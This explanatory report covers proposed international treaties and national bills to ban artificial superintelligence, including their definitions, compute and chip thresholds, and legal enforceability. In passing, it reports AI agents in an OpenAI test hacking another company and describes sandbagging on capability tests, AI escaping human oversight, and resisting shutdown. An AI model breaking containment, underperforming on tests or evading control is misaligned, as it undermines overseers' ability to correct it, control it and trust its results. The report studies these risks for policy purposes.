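# International agreements to ban artificial superintelligence and how national law would carry them out

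## What is a superintelligence ban, and who is proposing one?

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition on building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Most proposals for a ban combine a treaty with national laws. In the treaty, states would promise one another not to develop ASI or let anyone on their territory develop it. National laws would then apply the ban to companies and researchers, with officials to enforce it and courts to punish violations.

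A ban would first affect a small number of companies, known as frontier AI developers, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some say openly that they are working toward superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company", a remark quoted in Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban.

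Most draft bans limit compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. The drafts repeatedly use the figure 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would take roughly a month to perform at the speeds developers usually achieve. In the *Summary* of its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, estimates that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much. Counting FLOP appeals to drafters because inspectors can check chips and electricity, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. But as algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model, so any fixed limit becomes less strict over time.

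### From a promise between states to a rule on companies

States first negotiate a treaty's text. Their representatives then sign it, which signals support but normally does not yet bind the state to the main obligations. A state confirms internationally that it is bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has approved it. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, or when another condition chosen by its drafters is met.

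A treaty's obligations fall on the state. The central clause of the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) begins "Each State Party undertakes to prohibit". That wording does not authorise an inspector to enter a data centre. A country generally needs implementing legislation to do that, meaning statutes and regulations that define the offence, name a regulator, give its staff powers to demand records and enter buildings, and set the penalty. Some constitutions make a ratified treaty part of national law automatically, but a court would still struggle to convict anyone under a clause that specifies no crime or sentence.

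### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Under the 2023 draft, states would ban any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. They would also explicitly ban human-level AI and ASI, regardless of how much compute went into them. The parties would later negotiate in good faith over an agency to check compliance and a protocol for outside inspections. The agency could lift the moratorium if it acquired compelling evidence that the agency itself could build such systems safely.

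The idea reached a much larger public in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. So did people who agree on very little else. Miotti lists Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A one-sentence statement can keep the support of such a varied group partly because it leaves out thresholds, inspectors and penalties.

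A month later MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a text that has all of these. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and, with its appendices, more than fifty pages. It proposes an agreement between the United States and China that other states would join later. Like the 2023 draft and the Statement, it is a conditional ban. MIRI says the aim is to prevent the "premature" creation of ASI and allow time for research into safe design.

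In 2026 the campaign moved into legislatures. By June, according to Miotti, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers had warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, "up to a ban", so a lawmaker could sign up without supporting prohibition. On 8 September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators were seeking a ban in Britain, through a bill that ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel MP introduced, and in the United States, through the Sanders–Casar bill in Congress.

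Two weeks after that, AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. Aguirre (2026) gives the sequence in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The executives asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, but did not ask states to ban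 what their companies are building.

### What governments have put in writing

The main text that governments issued that week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also stops well short of a ban. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from twenty states and the European Commission signed it, and the President of the Republic of Finland published it. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and it asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its third request, the closest to treaty language, is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could one day police a ban. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

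On 9 November a smaller group made more detailed commitments, but these did not include a ban. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. The declaration opens with a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", so it assumes that development will continue.

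The talks between the United States and China matter more than either declaration, since a ban without those two would leave out the countries that lead the field. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Despite its name, the dialogue is not a negotiation about ASI, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. However, the Chinese government's text has "AI" in the same places, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows by quoting the two texts side by side.

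The two written versions use different labels but match in content. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items and nothing else on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first round had already taken place that month as part of the trade negotiations. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi pressed for human control of AI at the summit, while Trump resisted restrictions.

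Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up the incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

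The United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), it covers UN reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, and the meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Bessent announced the trip's best-known AI result orally after returning to the United States, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained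 by 28 November how this would work. Even a firm rule of this kind would govern only how armed forces use AI and would not limit how capable AI may become.

None of these intergovernmental texts contains a prohibition or a promise to negotiate one. The drafts of a ban come from non-profits and individual legislators. MIRI did not expect states to adopt its treaty straight away, and outlined stages leading up to it. First, the two powers would jointly pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits only after that. The September deal delivered a channel, which is part of the second stage, but the AI outcomes that the two governments announced do not include the first-stage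 pledge.

### The case for a ban

Miotti's argument for prohibition has several steps, and a sceptic could dispute any of them. First, developers create these systems by training them on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and mostly cannot read their inner workings. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that we understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside. Next, capabilities are growing much faster than research into control. An ASI that nobody controlled would pursue its own objectives and could overpower a state's security services, whereas a human still decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. Finally, one careful company cannot solve the problem, because a less careful one can rush ahead.

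That last step turns a safety worry into a case for a treaty. MIRI calls it a coordination problem because no state gains from a machine that escapes human control, but each gains from being slightly ahead of its rivals, so none wants to stop alone. MIRI is also much more pessimistic than most people in the debate, and holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods.

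The Hugging Face hack supports the claim that developers cannot reliably contain their current systems, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody will learn to control much stronger ones. Miotti's statement that there is no technical solution in sight is a judgement about the prospects of a research field, and informed people differ on it. A reader who puts the danger far below MIRI's estimate could still favour a ban if control research looks slow and a mistake would be irreversible.

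Proponents also have to show that a ban could work, and for this they point to hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Large data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to track one being built in the United Arab Emirates. This is decent evidence that states could find big facilities, but finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder.

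### Objections and replies

One objection is that a ban is premature. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could rival even a cat at learning. On that view, a treaty would outlaw something nobody knows how to build and hamper useful research in the meantime. Events have weakened this argument, since AI agents that escape a test and break into another company's systems are already a practical problem. Proponents have a second reply, which does not depend on how close ASI is. Because algorithms are improving and chips are getting smaller and more efficient, Miotti expects the resources needed to build ASI to shrink, possibly within a few years, until nobody can monitor them. If so, governments that wait for certainty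 would be unable to enforce a ban.

Others doubt that rivals would comply. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that thinks this way will see a ban as helping whoever cheats. Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in cooperation. Supporters of a ban reply that no country has an interest in anyone building ASI, including itself, and that a coalition could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti adds that people were just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945.

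Non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and North Korea all built them after the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has survived that because states can own nuclear weapons without using them. Proponents of a ban argue that a single ASI anywhere could be fatal, so by their reasoning a ban would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has.

A third camp accepts the danger and thinks licensing would deal with it. Under a licensing system, a developer may build a powerful model only if it first proves to a regulator that the model is safe. FLI, which organised the 2025 Statement, now asks for something close to this. In Aguirre's statement during the UN week, the institute called on every country to make companies guarantee that their systems are controllable, both before development and before release, and to impose liability, including criminal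 liability for executives. It also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Miotti objects that evaluations before deployment are far from enough to meet the threat. One reason is that a system able to overpower its developer is dangerous as soon as it is running, well before any release. FLI's version partly avoids this problem by also requiring proof before development. A strict enough licence would have much the same effect as a ban, because if no company can prove that it would control an ASI, no company gets permission. The practical differences are who decides and how well a regulator would resist a company that claims to have the proof.

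A ban could also forgo much of the scientific and economic progress that the governments behind the September Call and the Paris declaration all expect from AI. Proponents answer that most of the benefits do not need superintelligence. The MIRI draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and Aguirre argues that "controllable AI tools" could cure diseases. But both the 2023 draft and the MIRI draft would stop training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that dozens of general-purpose models had already passed by 2025, so they would also block successors to products that people use every day, though the MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise some specialised runs above the limit, for example for medical purposes. How much benefit a ban would forgo therefore depends a lot on where drafters draw the line between superintelligence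 and AI that is merely very useful.

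## How can a law define a machine that does not yet exist?

Lawmakers could distinguish superintelligence from merely useful AI by what a system would do to the world (outcome), what it can do (capability), what went into making it (inputs) or what its makers were doing (activity). The choice determines what a prosecutor would have to prove and how early they could prove it.

| Line drawn by | What a prosecutor must prove | When the proof could first exist |
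|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The system caused the forbidden harm, or could cause it | After the harm, or, if the law says "could", once a system exists |
| Capability | The system can do certain things at a stated level, such as break into networks unaided | Once testers have a finished or partly trained model to run |
| Inputs | The developer used more than a set amount of compute | During training, as soon as the count passes the limit |
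| Activity | The defendant did a forbidden kind of work, often with a certain aim | At the first experiment, before anyone trains a large model |

Compute is the easiest of these to prove, but the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft and its drafters' notes, estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of a fixed size would produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute (3^5) at the start. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call this kind of gap between a rule's wording and its purpose the "governance misspecification problem".

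Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but testers can run them only once a model exists, and the results depend on how well they bring out its abilities. A capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A ban on activities can stop work earliest, and it covers new methods that need little compute. But forbidden research may use the same code and staff as ordinary research, so a prosecutor would often have to use plans and emails to prove that the research was forbidden.

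### Three draft definitions

Article II of the MIRI draft defines ASI as AI so superhuman in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A machine only has to be capable of this to meet the definition, so the law could apply before any destruction occurred. But no safe experiment would settle whether a given machine has that capability, so a court would have to rely on predictions from experts, who disagree.

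The draft treaty avoids this problem with a presumption. A development project that breaks the draft's limits on training without authorisation from the treaty's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector then has to show only that the training run was over the limit and unauthorised. The draft gives the accused no way to rebut the assumption. A company that trained an oversized weather model without permission would count as having tried to build ASI, even if it only wanted to forecast rain.

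Presuming intent from the size of a training run may be tolerable between states. It avoids long arguments about intentions, and the technical body can approve harmless large runs in advance. The same presumption would cause trouble in a criminal statute. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have thought the law required it to presume intent. The European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits. A legislature could avoid the problem by making the unauthorised oversized run itself the crime, since prosecutors would then not have to prove what the run was meant to achieve.

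The draft counts something as a training run only if it changes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The presumption would therefore not apply to a developer who made an existing model far more capable by giving it better tools or by running thousands of copies together.

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, which the bill lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Judges already deal with damage to national security, so this test is more familiar to them than one based on the end of humanity.

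The definition does not mention intelligence, and it may cover more systems than its drafters want. "Neutralise" suggests defeating the state, but "circumvent" is much weaker. An AI system that repeatedly evaded the intelligence services to steal military secrets might qualify even if it were mediocre at everything except hacking. But the wording is ambiguous. The list joins the four authorities with "and", so a defence lawyer would argue that a system must be able to circumvent all of them.

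ControlAI and Alex Sobel had earlier tried a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed addition to a cyber security bill, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three. The amendment would only have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, so nobody could have been imprisoned because of how the definition was worded.

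The American definition is the broadest. In the summary published by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is ASI if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

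The sponsors have not used one consistent wording. The bill's full text was not yet public when they announced it on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). That day's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), described systems that "surpass human intelligence", that could overthrow governments, or that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The Associated Press received the bill before its unveiling on 23 September and reported that it defines ASI as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). That may be a journalist's paraphrase, but the wording matters a great deal, because a ban on systems that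 "match" human ability would cover more than a ban on systems that "exceed" it.

### One system under all three texts

Suppose a company sets out to build an office system that matches experts at most desk work, including accounting, legal drafting and programming, but could not defeat a state. The company trains it above the treaty's limits without asking permission.

Under the MIRI draft, the office system is not ASI, since it could not destroy humanity. The presumption still applies to the project once the training run passes the limit, even if the system is unfinished. Scher and colleagues intend this because they want to halt development before anyone builds a human-level system that could automate AI research and so lead to ASI sooner. If the company kept its training within the limits, neither the definition nor the presumption would apply, and the treaty could stop the project only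 through its separate restrictions on research.

The office system probably falls outside section 3 of the British bill too, unless a court reads "circumvent" broadly. But the bill also makes it a crime to facilitate the development of ASI, including by working on certain precursors such as automated AI research. AI research is desk work, so a company aiming for expert performance at most desk work would struggle to show that it had excluded it. If prosecutors could prove that the company designed its project to automate AI research, they could charge it before the system existed.

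Without proof of that intention, they would need to show recklessness, meaning that the company took a substantial risk of helping to develop ASI that a reasonable developer would not have taken. The bill presumes a substantial risk if the work has produced, or is closely connected with, a "material" improvement in one of several dangerous skills, such as hacking. Evidence of such an improvement would usually come from testing a model after some training. So the British bill can apply before or after the system is built, depending on what the company's own documents show about its plans.

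The Sanders–Casar summary covers the office system under its first half, because the system matches humans across a broad range of tasks. If the statute said "exceeds" instead, as Cappelletti reports, the first half would not cover a system that only equals experts, and neither would the second. The choice of verb could therefore determine whether someone faces up to twenty years in prison under the bill.

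In principle, the American ban applies before the system is built, since it covers development and penalizes attempts. But a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a half-trained model was going to match humans. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would be more useful at that stage, because the government could enforce it without showing that anyone was building ASI.

### Would the broadest definition cover products already on sale?

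Read literally, the definition in the Sanders–Casar summary would probably cover commercial models available in late 2026. These models write software, solve difficult mathematics problems, translate, and draft legal documents, all better than most people, which looks like a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or a specialist. The leading models easily meet the first standard, but the second is a closer case because they remain uneven and do some easy things badly. The wording about easy modification extends the definition further, since a developer may have trained a model to refuse tasks that it could still perform.

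The result would be drastic, since the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any ASI. The sponsors do not seem to intend this. Their bill separately pauses "advanced" AI and later lets developers deploy it with federal approval, which makes sense only if some advanced AI falls short of superintelligence. A court would therefore have good reason to read the definition of superintelligence narrowly. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Still, a company deciding whether to keep selling its main product would not want to depend on a court reading the definition that way. Congress could fix much of the problem by saying which humans and which tasks it means.

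### The lawyer's objection to outcome definitions

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger tsvibt asked how anyone could define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, or the act of trying to write an AGI, but also wondered whether vagueness was such a problem, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Katalina, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, answered on the forum LessWrong in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025).

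The lawyer argues that a law banning whatever leads to human extinction would take effect only when nobody is left to enforce it. The lawyer also argues that a legal system can survive a court mistaking murder for manslaughter, but a ban on AGI must not be "80% avoided", a phrase Katalina uses about multinationals' taxes. Companies would have their lawyers find grey areas so they could meet the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. The post therefore calls for precise thresholds on precursor capabilities, such as the ability to replicate or seize resources, and for strict liability, which means punishing a breach without proof of intent.

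Taken literally, the timing argument does not defeat any of the three drafts, because all three depend on what a system *could* do. But a weaker version does hold. Proof that a system could destroy humanity might become convincing only when it is too late to act. This is presumably why MIRI added the presumption and ControlAI added precursors.

The post's main precedent is nuclear law, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. The quantities that the post treats as legal limits, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses them to plan inspections. A state that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a bomb is still in breach. Nuclear law therefore offers better support for combining a general prohibition with technical figures for inspectors than for relying on figures alone.

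In the comments on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, one reader doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, since the ones they had seen restricted training compute or chips. The lawyer conceded that the claim was probably too broad and said it was aimed at how campaigners talk. Another reader argued for starting with a definition that is too wide and narrowing it as knowledge grows, because waiting for an accurate one uses up the time left to act. The lawyer agreed that a ban could not wait for a perfect definition.

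A commenter working in Tokyo questioned the demand for bright lines. By this account, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that violate their spirit. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but is not bound by them if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Companies have less reason to test the limits of a rule when they don't know exactly where those limits are. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that firms would move risky projects abroad. Courts also demand clearer warning for a prison sentence than for a tax bill.

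One suggestion was to reverse the definition and treat every system as AGI unless it was a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as one trained only on protein structures. A critic replied that by the same logic a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. But physicists can rule out the water because they know how much fissile material a bomb needs, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. The MIRI draft applies a little of this approach to training runs above a certain size. They may use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer must get permission before using a new one.

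### Why criminal law demands a clear definition

The lawyer wants precision to stop companies from escaping. Human rights law also requires it, to protect people from punishment they could not have foreseen. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state, forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime when they committed it. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the article also requires offences to be clearly defined, so that people can tell from the wording, with the help of court decisions if necessary, which acts would make them liable.

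A law's definitions can be somewhat imprecise and still support a conviction. *Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager whom French courts had convicted of selling medicinal products outside a pharmacy. The law's definition of a medicinal product was disputable at the edges, but the European Court of Human Rights let the conviction stand, partly because people running a business can take legal advice. Under that reasoning, a frontier AI company with a large legal department would struggle to argue that a ban was too unclear to follow, though a doctoral student might have a stronger case.

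In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process leads to a similar rule, the vagueness doctrine. A criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The court added that laws that require a jury to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did are generally acceptable.

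A crime of building AI that "could" destroy humanity would be uncomfortably close to the clause in *Johnson*, since a jury would have to imagine an unprecedented event and estimate its likelihood. The British test for recklessness looks safer because it concerns the risk in the defendant's own project. But the bill counts an improvement in a dangerous skill as material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase", and a conviction for facilitating ASI can bring life imprisonment. Ministers could make this more definite by publishing test scores, though the scores would not be conclusive under the bill. This makes the rule harder to game, but a company could stay below every published score and still face prosecution.

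Drug law has had to cover drugs that do not exist yet, because chemists keep inventing new ones. The US Analogue Act treats a new substance as an illegal drug if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a banned one. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a seller knew what kind of substance it was, and observed that such a requirement eases concerns about a law's vagueness. The comparison with AI is limited because a laboratory can compare two molecules, but no superintelligence exists to compare a new model with.

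*McFadden* also shows why the lawyer's two demands need to go together. Strict liability is fair enough when the legal limit is a number that a developer can check in advance. If the limit were an open-ended phrase such as "match or exceed human cognitive performance", strict liability would punish people for failing to predict how a court would read it. A law that keeps such a phrase needs to require proof of intent or recklessness. Most of the post's examples of strict liability lead to fines or compensation, and one of them, American export-control law, requires proof of wilfulness before anyone goes to prison.

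Even a numerical limit must be public before it can bind anyone. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits and the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, for an initial thirty days. A state could order a company to stop a training run on the day of such a change, but under Article 7 it could not convict the company for the part of the run that was lawful before the change.

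## What would states promise not to do?

A treaty depends less on a disputed definition of ASI if its specific rules forbid things that inspectors can count. In Article I of the MIRI draft, each party makes a general promise not to develop or deploy ASI, attempt to do so, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to. Later articles turn this promise into limits on training runs, chips and research.

Article I bars parties from permitting not only ASI itself but also activities that "materially advance toward" it, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop ASI projects in countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues deliberately made this wording stronger than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them.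 Article I also denies countries outside the treaty any chips or chip factories that could lead to ASI without supervision.

### Limits on training

Developers usually build a model in two stages, and Article IV limits both. In pre-training, they use a huge body of data to adjust the model's parameters until it has learned general patterns. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further to give the model particular skills or habits.

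| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, but under the bans below | Inspectors must approve it first | More than a week |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, any training | Banned | More than two years |

The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Because no treaty could recall those copies, the draft lets people keep running existing models, including today's chatbots, but forbids large modifications to them.

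For a run in the middle band, the developer's government must first give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either country can refuse. A Brazilian university would need consent from both countries for a run that sixteen chips could finish in eight days. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from people connected to MIRI that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less strict. It treats a run as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

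States have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But a fixed limit on computing power would weaken over ten years in a way that a limit on warship tonnage did not, because the same number of FLOP produces a better model every year.

### Rules on chips

A limit on training would achieve little if people could train models in secret. Article V therefore requires states to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

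The number sixteen fits the training limits. At its peak, one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16, which gives:

- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

Chips run well below their peak speed during real training. Scher and colleagues get the same times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, at half its peak speed. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed would need four years in the first case and two weeks in the second.

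Somebody with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore break the approval rule within a week or two, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to break. The same person could download a powerful old model and retrain it past that limit in 73 days, at a site that no inspector had reason to visit. Cutting the permitted cluster to eight chips, which the drafters mention as a possible revision, would only lengthen this to about five months.

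A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

The draft does not require governments to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

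Under Article VI, monitors would track new chips from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. A factory that the monitors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chip-making machines are stricter, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Each sale of these machines would need consensus on the treaty's governing council. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

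### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Estimates differ on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The MIRI draft assumes it falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. The paper puts models and tests on a single statistical scale, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. If the yearly factor is *r*, then *t* years after a limit *L* is set, a run at that limit can match what would have needed *L* × *r*^*t* of compute when the limit was set.

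For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the two rates give the following equivalents:

| Years after the limit is set | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

The drafters wanted a margin of safety, so they set the limit slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With training efficiency improving threefold a year, a run at the limit could have produced a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026. This is not a disaster, since DeepSeek-V3 has not endangered anyone's survival, but the margin was gone before any state had signed an agreement.

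The chip rule weakens at the same rate. To give the same protection, the threshold of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. If the rate were sixfold a year, the threshold would drop below a single H100 during the second year. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

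These figures could overstate the problem. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore be too high for runs near 10^22 FLOP. Both rates also reflect conditions in which companies pay large teams to find improvements. A treaty that restricted this research should slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

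Estimates of algorithmic progress could also be too low. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a figure ten times that of Ho and colleagues. One reader objected that this result depends on a few notoriously inefficient models, such as Grok 3, but conceded that later models do match them with much less compute. This matters for a ban because a would-be violator can copy the efficient method.

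### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that some models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

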